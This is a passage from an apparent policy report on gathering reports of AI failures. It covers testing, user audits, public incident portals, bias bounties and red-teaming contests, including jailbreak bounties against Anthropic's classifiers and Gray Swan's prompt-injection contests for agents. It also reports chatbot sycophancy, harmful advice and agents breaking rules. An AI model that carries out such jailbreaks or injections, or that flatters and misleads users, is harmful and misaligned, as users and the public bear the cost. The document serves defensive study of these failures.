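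How long a test should run depends on how rare a failure the company wants to catch. The number of conversations needed for a 95% chance that a failure occurs at least once is about three divided by its rate. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 conversations, which 500 testers holding four conversations a day would complete in 15 days. Getting a report of the failure could take more than a year if testers flag failures as rarely as BlenderBot's users seem to have done. The company would do better to have staff read a random sample of the conversations, with the testers' consent, than to wait for flags.

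Some harms also develop only as a person keeps using a model. In its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A test in which each person tries the model for an afternoon can't detect dependence on it. It would make sense to have a smaller group continue testing for several weeks and interview them at the end.

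Before the test begins, the company should decide what would stop the release, because good ratings and an announced launch date make it easy to explain away bad news. For example, it could agree to delay a release after a single confirmed answer that recommends a lethal dose. For vaguer worries, it could agree that if three of 20 expert testers independently describe the same change in behaviour, it will hold the release until staff have built and run a test for that change. These numbers are invented, and a company would have to adjust them based on how many false alarms they cause. Under a rule like this, testers' unease about GPT-4o might have led to a test for sycophancy in April 2025, but only if they had described the problem in similar terms.

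### What ordinary users find when they look

In *user-led auditing*, an organiser asks ordinary users to search for failures and gives them tools to do it. This approach falls between pressing a report button and hunting for a bounty. Deng and colleagues built a tool for this, WeAudit, for image generators. They asked 45 students at a US university to look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, a public image model. After a ten-minute introduction, the students searched for 40 minutes, and over the next three weeks they could discuss one another's findings in a forum. They produced 164 reports.

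About 74% of the reports compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan thought the pictures for "Pakistani people" were fine until they appeared next to those for "Indian people", which were visibly better. The student called the difference unfair. A user who saw only the first set would have had nothing to report. However, the tool was designed to encourage comparison, so the 74% figure is weak evidence of how often people would compare prompts without it.

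All ten industry practitioners who reviewed the results found the reports useful, particularly the explanations of why an image was harmful and to whom. But most of the students examined the same subjects, even though the tool showed them which ones others had neglected. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags they used to describe the affected groups.

The researchers also recruited 84 crowdworkers to check the reports. On average, 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. For a few reports, most checkers could not, although every member of the research team could. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people whose backgrounds were rare among the checkers. An organiser who discards reports that most checkers don't understand could lose the knowledge that outsiders were supposed to bring.

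The claim that users find what experts miss is plausible, but WeAudit is only indirect evidence for it because the researchers did not have experts audit the same model for comparison. Deng and colleagues cite a more convincing earlier study, in which people with disabilities examined AI-generated images and noticed that these mostly showed disabled people as wheelchair users who were sad, lonely and inactive. Someone without a disability could easily see nothing wrong with each picture.

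AI assistants help users find more failures, but the users' reports then partly reflect the AI's judgement. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to make shopping chatbots fail, both with and without help from AI. On average, 4.0% of their attempts succeeded without help and 14.2% with it. The participants often accepted the AI's judgement of whether an answer was a failure, and its draft of the report, with little change. Four practitioners who examined the results wanted to know what the participants had and hadn't tried, and whether they could repeat a successful attempt after a fix.

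### Channels outside the developer

Some people would rather not report to the company that made the product, and others have done so without result. The best-known alternative is the AI Incident Database, whose editors review submissions from the public and combine reports of the same event into one incident. Because it relies on news coverage, it is much better at preserving cases that are already public than at discovering private ones.

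Researchers have sought out reports of harm in private conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports that people submitted through a survey, which had separate questions for parents, siblings and partners. Relatives can report cases that users may not, since a person who believes a chatbot's delusional claims has no reason to complain about them, but they may know little about what the chatbot wrote. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined app reviews of the companion chatbot Replika, in which users described sexual messages they hadn't asked for. Some said the experience had left them "traumatized". Reviews are public and easy to write, but they rarely include the full exchange, and some of the reviewers believed that a human had been writing to them.

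Under a California law in force since January 2026, members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal that accepts these reports confidentially. Under the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, the form only has to cover the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

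Very few harmful answers will qualify, because the law concerns catastrophic risk. CalMatters summarises this as AI killing more than 50 people through a cyberattack, harming people with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or causing more than $1 billion in theft or damage. The statute's list of critical safety incidents also includes some smaller events, such as a developer losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. A chatbot giving one man bad advice about salt would come nowhere near qualifying. Critics quoted by CalMatters object that the law leaves out disinformation and discrimination.

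The public's reports also have a weaker legal status than the developers'. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and the office must review their reports, but it "may" review those from the public. Californians can't obtain the reports through public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office has to publish an anonymised summary every year, but only of incidents it has reviewed, so a report it didn't review might never be counted. Until the first summary comes out, it is hard to say whether the public uses the portal.

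This portal is separate from whistleblower channels, which are for employees, though people sometimes confuse the two. The same California law protects workers who assess critical safety risks at AI companies. Laguerre (2026) reported in *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* that New York's attorney general invited AI workers in September 2026 to report unsafe conduct confidentially. An engineer who knows that managers ignored a failed test needs protection against losing her job, whereas a user knows only what the chatbot wrote and mostly needs someone to read the report.

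### Who does not report

Medicine has much longer experience of asking people to report harm, and most of the harm still goes unreported. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, found that a median of 94% of reactions never reached the reporting systems. The estimate that BlenderBot users failed to flag about 96% of inappropriate messages is close to this, but probably by coincidence. Reporting a drug reaction usually means filling in a form about a patient, whereas flagging a message takes two clicks, so one would, if anything, expect a higher reporting rate for messages.

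Some users stay silent because complaining can be unpleasant. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of companion chatbots said they had tried to report harm and been deflected, blamed or ignored. One received a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested that the user had probably tried to jailbreak the chatbot. Another left a different service because its developers became confrontational with people who raised legitimate problems. These few accounts come from people with a grievance, but a user treated this way is unlikely to report again.

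Researchers seem to have done little to measure directly which people report least. Those who can't tell that anything is wrong are probably the least likely to report. Children may not know that they can complain, and users who write in a language the company's staff don't read may see no point. A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may be in the worst position, because the accusation appears in a stranger's conversation and only the stranger can use the report button.

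A more prominent button would do little for most of these people. Developers could instead accept reports from relatives, doctors and people named in an answer, without requiring an account or a transcript. They could also contact a random sample of users a few weeks after a conversation about health or money and ask what happened next. This might have reached the man in the bromide case, although many users would not reply and some would find the question intrusive.

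## Running a bounty or a contest

A bounty or contest needs more preparation than a report button. Entrants want to know in advance what counts as a success and, if they win nothing, why. The organiser has to define a testable target, decide who may enter, give entrants access to the right system, write a *rubric* (the criteria for scoring entries), set the duration, judge the entries and publish the results.

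The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a campaign group, described most of the options in its report *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* (2022). AJL interviewed leading practitioners of software bounties, so much of its evidence comes from software security. The report lists "design levers", including who may take part, how long the programme lasts, how much access entrants get and who may publish the findings.

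### Defining the target

A target is testable if two judges would usually agree on whether an entry met it. "Make the chatbot write something harmful" is a poor target by this standard. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which opened applications for a private bounty in August 2024, gave a much clearer one. A jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

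A narrow target like this makes entries easy to judge and compare, but it can leave out findings that matter. The software developer Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic looked only for a universal jailbreak, since one that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. This criticism is fair to make of the headline result, but less so of the bounty, because Anthropic scaled its payments to the number of questions answered.

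A contest with a broad scope can reveal failures the organiser never thought of. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, entrants could report any behaviour that contradicted a model's documentation. The judges had to assess the argument in each report separately, which took far more work than counting answers.

Another of AJL's levers is whether the target organisation consents. Most programmes accept reports only about organisations that have agreed to receive them. An independent group can instead invite reports about a company's product without asking the company. The company then can't steer entrants towards an easy target, but entrants get no special access and may have no protection if the company objects.

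### Choosing entrants and giving them access

Open contests attract people whom a selection panel would probably have rejected. The most successful entrant in Gray Swan's early public red-teaming contests was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Vetting entrants, however, makes it safer to show them dangerous questions and unreleased systems, and keeps the number of entries manageable. Anthropic started with an invitation-only bounty partly so it could give timely feedback.

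Opening a contest to everyone doesn't guarantee a varied group of winners. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* identified five bias bounty programmes, four of them open to the public, but the winners mostly had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. Such skills probably help people win, and people without them may be less likely to enter. The review recommends tasks that require no coding. It also describes a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties, where participants raised the risks of exposure to harmful content and of forced outing. Requiring real names may deter some of the people whose knowledge the organiser most needs.

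Entrants should test exactly the system that the public uses or will use, including its filters and settings. Participants in Anthropic's standing bounty get free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the same filters as the live version. A separate copy lets the organiser record every prompt and keeps attacks away from the ordinary service, but someone has to keep it identical to the public system.

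Entrants in a *closed-box* test have the same access as the public, while those in an *open-box* test also get material such as the code or internal documents. Extra access saves time and may reveal why a failure occurs, but it can make a system look easier to break than it would be for an ordinary attacker. Anthropic took a middle course in its private bounty by describing the design of its safeguards to participants without giving them the code.

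### Writing the rubric

Twitter's 2021 bias bounty had an unusually detailed rubric. Users had complained in 2020 that the company's tool for cropping preview images was racially biased. Twitter studied the tool, withdrew part of it, and then offered outsiders prizes for demonstrating further harms. Entrants received the cropping code and the model that predicted which part of an image people would look at first. They had one week to submit a description of the harm, evidence, a proposed score and code that reproduced the result.

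Four judges scored the entries. The starting score depended on the type of harm. Stereotyping, for example, earned more than damage to someone's reputation, and harms from ordinary photographs earned more than harms that required a doctored image. The judges then applied multipliers for severity, the number of people affected, the quality of the evidence and several other criteria.

Five of about 30 entrants in Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty shared $7,000, including $3,500 for first place. The winner built a tool that altered faces to make Twitter's cropping algorithm less likely to crop them out, and found that the algorithm favoured younger faces with light skin and stereotypically feminine features, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*. AlgorithmWatch called the programme an unprecedented experiment in openness, but objected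 that it fell far short of addressing the harms of algorithmic bias. It considered the cropping algorithm less important than the algorithms that order users' timelines and target advertisements, which remained closed.

AJL criticised the multiplier for the number of people affected because it discourages entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. Suppose two entries have the same starting score of 20 and equally good evidence, but one reports harm to a large group (a multiplier of 1.5) and the other to a small one (1.0). The first gets 30 points and the second 20, even if the harm to each person is equally severe. An organiser could avoid this by scoring the severity of harm to each person and the number of people affected separately, with a prize for each score. AJL also regretted that Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores, which would have shown how the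 rubric worked in practice.

Globus-Harris and colleagues, whose work the 2025 review summarises, propose a rubric that a computer can apply. An entrant submits a group of people for whom a model performs badly, and another model that does better for them. The organiser tests the claim on data that entrants haven't seen, and can base the payment on the size of the group and of the improvement. In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, combining manual analysis with automated methods worked better than automated methods alone. The framework needs a known right answer for each case, so it suits models that predict loan repayment better than it suits chatbots. Paying by group size would also recreate the problem in Twitter's rubric.

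*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic scored answers by their detail in its private bounty. The researchers had models without safeguards answer each harmful question, then listed the details that kept appearing. Another AI model checked how many of those details were in each answer an entrant got from the chatbot. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from a model without safeguards. This is a better test than checking whether the chatbot refused, because an answer can comply with a request and still contain nothing useful.

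### Duration, judges and publication

A contest with a closing date concentrates effort and makes judging easier to plan. A standing programme can catch flaws that a new model or filter introduces, but it needs judges indefinitely. Among bias bounties with a published duration, the shortest lasted a week and the longest two months.

A short contest can make safeguards look stronger than they are. In Anthropic's public demo in February 2025, nobody had completed all the levels after five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh. If the demo had closed after five days, the company could have reported that nobody had beaten its safeguards. Organisers should therefore estimate roughly how long success takes before setting the closing date, perhaps by running a small trial with skilled testers.

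Companies can judge entries themselves, pay a bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to do it, or bring in an independent body. A company's staff know the system best but have a reason to play down its faults. Platforms have experience and can mediate disputes, but the companies are their customers. AJL found that in software security this tends to make platforms favour the companies, for instance when deciding whether a finding can become public. Whoever judges, it makes sense to have two people score the same 10 or 20 trial entries before the contest opens. If their scores differ widely, the rubric needs more work.

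AJL distinguishes three publication arrangements. Entrants may publish freely after an agreed time, as Twitter allowed; they may coordinate publication with the company; or they may have to keep their findings secret. Secrecy is easier to justify for a jailbreak that yields weapons information than for a biased cropping tool. Even when findings are secret, the organiser can usually publish the rules, the number of participants, the hours spent and the distribution of scores without helping attackers.

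### Bias bounties after Twitter

The 2025 review found four other organisations offering bias bounties, all of them based in the United States:

| Organiser | Task | Duration | Prize money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels the skin tone, perceived gender and age of synthetic faces | Six weeks | $16,000 | The reviewers found no announcement of winners |
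| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Find discriminatory answers from a language model through a chat interface | Six weeks | $24,000 | The winner found discrimination against pregnant women and a tendency to assume that senior officers were men |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Three contests, on harmful language-model outputs, extremist images and sites for planting trees | Six weeks to two months each | $9,900 to $10,000 each | Winners announced for all three |
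| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Find biases in the models of paying customers, by invitation | Set by the customer | Depends on the bias | Private |

Organisers use the term "bias bounty" for quite different activities. Twitter and the Department of Defense asked people to find biases in existing systems. The Bias Buccaneers and Humane Intelligence mostly asked entrants to build models or improve data, so their results are less informative about products already in use.

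A search in November 2024 found that Twitter was still the only company to have run a public bias bounty on its own AI tool. The search was only in English, so it may have missed programmes elsewhere. Companies may avoid bias bounties because opening one can look like an admission of bias and the findings could force them to withdraw a product.

### How the DEF CON judges treated statistical evidence

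DEF CON held its first large public red-teaming event for language models, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, in August 2023, with chatbots from several companies. Humane Intelligence later used data from the challenge for the first of its bias bounties. The 2024 event, Generative Red Team 2, had a single target, the Open Language Model (OLMo) from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

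The organisers wrote deliberately ambitious documentation for OLMo and challenged participants to prove it wrong. A panel made up mainly of staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, used a rubric to judge whether a report was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether the behaviour contradicted the documentation. The panel first checked each report quickly, and fully reviewed only those that passed. It returned most reports to their submitters at the first stage.

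Judges most often rejected a report because it showed only one example of a known type of failure. Participants with a security background were used to showing that an attack worked once, which is often enough for a software bug, but the judges wanted evidence of a systematic flaw. For example, if the documentation claims that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, one harmful answer is compatible with that claim, but 20 harmful answers to 50 requests would contradict it, as long as the participant chose the requests without knowing which would succeed.

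The organisers recorded every prompt and answer, which made it hard for participants to submit only the failures and leave out the refusals. Spot checks of several reports showed that the data didn't support the participants' arguments. The software didn't let participants label answers as safe or unsafe by hand. McGregor and colleagues consider manual labelling the most valuable feature they could add, because without it participants had to describe their judgements in free text.

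During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 award for interesting single examples and kept a $500 award for systematic flaws. Participants soon realised they could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so that evening the judges stopped paying the smaller award for jailbreaks. Both the original standard and the change frustrated one security engineer. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and finished with $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

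McGregor and colleagues recommend building a programme around systematic flaws while offering limited recognition for single examples. This seems sensible, since a small award kept one engineer involved long enough to produce better work. That result also depended on judges explaining their decisions in person, so an online contest would need worked examples of accepted and rejected reports instead.

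Successful reports led to changes in OLMo's documentation. For example, a participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the developers added a statement that the model was not suitable for legal advice. Such a warning may help companies decide whether to build on the model, but it won't stop OLMo from giving the advice.

### Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers

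Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifier filters in a private bounty, a public demo and then another private bounty.

| | Private bounty, 2024 | Public demo, February 2025 | Private bounty, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind the filters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons | Universal jailbreaks on the same four types of weapon |
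| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 who passed the first question | Earlier participants and newly vetted applicants |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | No figure in Anthropic's summary |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 | Up to $25,000 offered for each universal jailbreak |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak | "A small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", from the bounty and other tests |

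The private bounty ran for about two months. Participants submitted 113 jailbreak reports. None passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five. The estimate of 4,720 hours comes from usage logs and a survey of participants. Its 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so Anthropic often cites the more cautious "over 3,000 hours".

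Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the public demo, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had more than 300,000 chat exchanges with the system. Two days after the demo opened, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants, one of them a team, passed all eight. Anthropic judged one jailbreak universal and another borderline, and paid all four entrants. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each successful entrant needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50.

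The demo produced a universal jailbreak and the private bounty did not, even though the demo involved fewer hours, most likely because their filters were different. The private bounty used a prototype so strict that it would have blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The demo probably used a newer design intended for real products, which blocks far fewer harmless requests and so is easier for attackers to get past.

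Participants in the demo also got much more feedback than those in the private bounty. For most of the private bounty, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed and try once more. In the demo, an automatic grader scored answers as often as participants wanted. Those who passed the sixth question used at least 40 rounds of feedback on it. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were correct.

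The choice of questions may also have contributed. In the private bounty, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so replacing a few questions could change the result. A lower pass mark is a less likely explanation, because the pass mark on seven of the demo's eight questions was more than half of an unguarded model's average score, while the private bounty set it at half for every question.

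Total hours are also a crude measure of effort. The average active participant in the private bounty spent about 26 hours, less than any successful entrant in the demo, though some participants surely spent much longer. No experiment has varied the filters, feedback and questions separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

Anthropic (2025) used its May 2025 bounty to test an updated version of the filters before release. Testing ended on 18 May, and participants moved to a standing programme that covered the new Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company had found effective remedies for the jailbreaks discovered.

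Anthropic has since tested another design in 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. It also mentions that someone found a universal jailbreak in an earlier "bug bounty", which was almost certainly the public demo.

### OpenAI's standing biological bounty

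OpenAI's biological bounties began as separate campaigns, such as the 2025 campaign, which used ten fixed questions for GPT-5. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was turning its GPT-5.5 campaign into a permanent private programme, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program. Participants still look for a universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined set of biosafety tasks. Testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end on 27 July, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope until OpenAI adds others.

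OpenAI doubled the top reward to $50,000 and said it might pay smaller amounts for partial success. It accepts applications continuously, so a researcher who finds a biological jailbreak no longer has to wait for the next campaign, though the company must still admit her.

Results from a standing programme with a fixed challenge can be compared from one model to the next. However, if the questions never change, the company may gradually adapt its safeguards to them and protect less well against other questions. Keeping half the questions and replacing the rest for each new model would reduce this risk while still allowing some comparison.

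### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan's contests test many companies' models on the same tasks. Its AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by several leading developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants tried to make agents break their rules, for example by disclosing a patient's medical records, in 44 simulated situations. The agents ran on 22 models, whose names Gray Swan hid from participants.

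New tasks appeared each week in four waves. Prizes totalling $171,800 rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a model. AI judges gave quick verdicts, and participants could appeal to human experts from the institute. This seems a good compromise, since no panel of people could judge 1.8 million attempts. But it relies on participants to notice mistakes, and they have no reason to appeal against a verdict that wrongly favours them.

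More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The success rate per session, which can include several attempts, was 12.7%. Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour tested. The ranking of models is less certain because OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had practised on the others.

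Gray Swan later worked with the UK institute and other partners to build an arena specifically for prompt injection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), rounds took place there in late 2025 and several times between January and August 2026. In October 2026 the company relaunched its platform with a $300,000 prompt injection contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios were to appear weekly until 2 November.

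Contests involving agents need extra precautions, since an agent that escapes from a simulation could do real damage. Gray Swan tries to break out of its own test environments before using them and monitors what the agents do. Its rules require a human participant to direct each agent, and it bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. The public platform offers only models with safeguards, but developers can test models without them in private arenas with vetted participants.

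Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The relaunched platform therefore includes exercises for beginners between the main contests. If he is right, a low number of successful attacks in a future contest might reflect a lack of skilled entrants as much as better models.

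### Common failures

If the target is vague, the judges have to define success while entrants wait. The DEF CON panel had to decide which outputs were harmful, even though the answer could depend on why a user wanted the information or which country's laws applied. A list of borderline examples, with a decision on each, would settle many such questions in advance. Organisers should also leave out subjects for which they can't find a qualified judge.

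Automatic graders can be inconsistent. The one in Anthropic's public demo refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. The company later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It also regraded the entries of two participants who had stopped one question short of finishing, which was prudent because only four entrants had succeeded and a single wrong verdict could have changed the headline result.

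A test system can differ from the intended one without anyone noticing. At DEF CON, a filter called WildGuard was supposed to block harmful exchanges with OLMo. The organisers had connected it so that it only sent OLMo an instruction to refuse, which OLMo didn't always follow. They discovered this while judging reports, many of which were partly due to the faulty connection. In Anthropic's private bounty, one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. Both discoveries were useful because a wrongly connected safeguard doesn't protect anyone, but an organiser that missed the cause would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the filter itself.

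Entrants also optimise for the scoring. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports in the private bounty mostly exploited the rubric. Some answers earned points by being very long, and others responded to a milder version of the question. These answers passed, though many probably scored much higher than their usefulness to an attacker justified. Participants had no reason to do better, since an answer earned its full reward once it reached the pass mark.

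An organiser can reduce this problem by having experts review the best entries before paying and by testing each winning method on questions that the entrant hasn't seen. Gray Swan applied a stricter AI judge when it selected attacks from its 2025 contest for a permanent test set. Stricter judging at that stage improves the data but comes too late to affect the prizes, so telling entrants about the stricter standard before they start would be fairer.

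## Paying and protecting those who report

Someone who finds a way to get dangerous answers from a chatbot can report the method, keep quiet about it or post it online. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that many people already look for such failures and share them on Twitter for their own entertainment. Posting gets them an audience within minutes, without filling in a form or waiting for a decision. To attract their reports, a developer has to offer something they value more and avoid giving them reasons to fear a ban or a lawsuit.

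### Why people report

Detailed evidence on motives comes from software security, where bug hunters look for flaws in return for rewards. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters what influenced their work. They then had 159 hunters rate the 54 resulting factors, and interviewed 24 hunters about their reasons.

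The researchers used the ratings to calculate a "worth" for each benefit of bug hunting. Money ranked highest (0.191), followed by learning (0.170), enjoyment (0.140) and protection from legal action (0.118). Altruism (0.062) and reputation (0.048) ranked much lower. In their statistical model, the chance that a hunter prefers one benefit to another is the first benefit's worth divided by the sum of both worths. A hunter would therefore prefer money to reputation about 80% of the time, but money to learning only about 53%.

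The hunters' main complaint was slow or missing replies, closely followed by disappointing decisions about their reports. Two interviewees said they sometimes don't report a possible bug because they expect an argument about scope. Another found exploiting bugs more attractive when a programme was frustrating. Replying promptly may therefore be a cheaper way than raising rewards to get more reports.

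This is weak evidence about people who report harmful answers from AI models. Akgul and colleagues began their research in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and recruited mainly people who had already published bug reports. Of those who rated the factors, 92% were men and 78% were under 30. A nurse who finds a dangerous answer may care much more about whether the company corrects it than about payment. Curiosity probably matters more for jailbreaks than for software bugs, since anyone can try a jailbreak in a chat window.

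Access can also be a reward. Anthropic's offer of free access to its latest model may appeal to a student who couldn't otherwise afford hundreds of hours of testing. Recognition is harder to offer for jailbreaks. OpenAI publicly credits outsiders who find security flaws, but participants in its biological bounty must keep their findings secret.

### What the programmes pay

The highest rewards vary widely, and the largest are for security flaws:

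| Programme | Highest reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | $7,500 | A severe flaw that the reporter can reproduce consistently |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program (July 2026) | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety tasks |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty (November 2026) | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | An exceptional critical flaw; other critical flaws in core products earn up to $30,000 before bonuses |
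| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | $35,000 | A new universal jailbreak, with payment depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program (October 2025) | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | An attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product |

OpenAI multiplies its security bonuses together. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The maximum of $171,925 implies another 1.15 for the most loyal participants. The same three bonuses would raise $30,000 to about $51,577, OpenAI's example of the new reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account in one click. The old reward was $6,500, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans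 ChatGPT*, which notes that the new amounts are illustrations, not sums OpenAI has paid.

Typical payments are much smaller. A few days after OpenAI's safety programme opened in March 2026, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported Bugcrowd figures showing that OpenAI had paid for two safety reports, at an average of $500. It had also paid for 417 security reports in total, with an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. The Effective Altruism Forum essay, written later, counted six paid safety reports and an average of $250 over the latest three months, which is the programme's minimum reward. Only the essay gives these later figures, though Quinn's make them plausible. With so few payments, the average may reflect only one or two reports, so it is a poor guide to what a serious finding would earn.

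Google had paid bug hunters over $430,000 for reports about its AI products by October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

### What a reporter can expect to earn

A large prize can still be poor pay if few people win it. The expected pay per hour is the chance of payment multiplied by the reward and divided by the hours of work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a skilled tester who spends 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak has a 5% chance of finding one and earning $25,000. Her expected pay is 0.05 × $25,000 ÷ 40, or about $31 an hour. For a smaller report with a 30% chance of earning $250 after 10 hours of work, the expected pay would be $7.50 an hour.

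The first calculation assumes that the company pays everyone who succeeds, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its full prize only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. If *n* testers each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If they are all equally likely to be first, each tester's chance of winning the full prize is (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/*n*.

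| Invented case | Chance of payment | Reward | Hours | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak, every finder paid | 5% | $25,000 | 40 | $31.25 |
| Only the first finder paid, 20 testers | 3.2% | $25,000 | 40 | $20.05 |
| Only the first finder paid, 100 testers | 1.0% | $25,000 | 40 | $6.21 |
| Small report | 30% | $250 | 10 | $7.50 |

With 100 testers, the famous prize pays less per hour than the small report. Testers usually don't know how many others are taking part, so they can easily overestimate their earnings.

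Figures from real programmes are similar. Anthropic's 2024 private bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour on average, but many participants presumably earned nothing. By mid-June 2023, more than 4,500 people had signed up for OpenAI's security programme, and the company had accepted 50 reports at an average of about $786 each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. That is less than $9 for each person who signed up, although many may never have looked for a bug.

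Low average pay doesn't necessarily keep people away. Testers may enjoy the work or learn from it, and $20 an hour is worth more in some countries than in others. About 40% of the hunters who rated factors for Akgul and colleagues lived in South Asia. But five of the 24 interviewees said the uncertain income stopped them from hunting bugs full time, and four kept another full-time job for a stable income.

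Companies have a good reason to pay only the first finder, because otherwise a finder could share a jailbreak with ten friends and each could claim the prize. But someone who independently finds the same jailbreak a day later has done just as much work, and has shown that the method isn't hard to rediscover. A company could pay a small fixed amount for such reports, up to a limit, and announce as soon as someone has won the main prize. In the software study, four interviewees said it helped when a company added them to the original report, even without payment, because this reassured them that their report really was a duplicate.

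### How rewards distort reporting

Paying for each report encourages people to divide one finding into several. A jailbreak that works on ten subjects could become ten reports, and the DEF CON judges saw participants mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each. Paying only for severe flaws may not attract some hunters, who ignore top rewards that they think they will never earn. Three of the software interviewees chose programmes based mainly on the rewards for minor and moderate bugs. It seems best to pay for the underlying flaw and increase the reward when the reporter shows that it affects more subjects.

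Rising rewards also give people a reason to hold findings back. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced that the company's top security reward would rise from $20,000 to $100,000 and that certain types of flaw would earn temporary bonuses. Anyone who found a universal biological jailbreak in June 2026 could have earned an extra $25,000 by waiting for OpenAI to double its reward in July.

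The financial case for waiting to report a flaw depends on the risk that someone else will report it first or the company will fix it. Suppose a tester knows that a $25,000 reward will double in three months. Waiting pays if she thinks the chance of losing the reward in the meantime is below 50%. If she thinks the reward has only an even chance of doubling, waiting pays only if that risk is below a third. Paying only the first finder makes waiting riskier and so discourages hoarding, even though it lowers expected pay.

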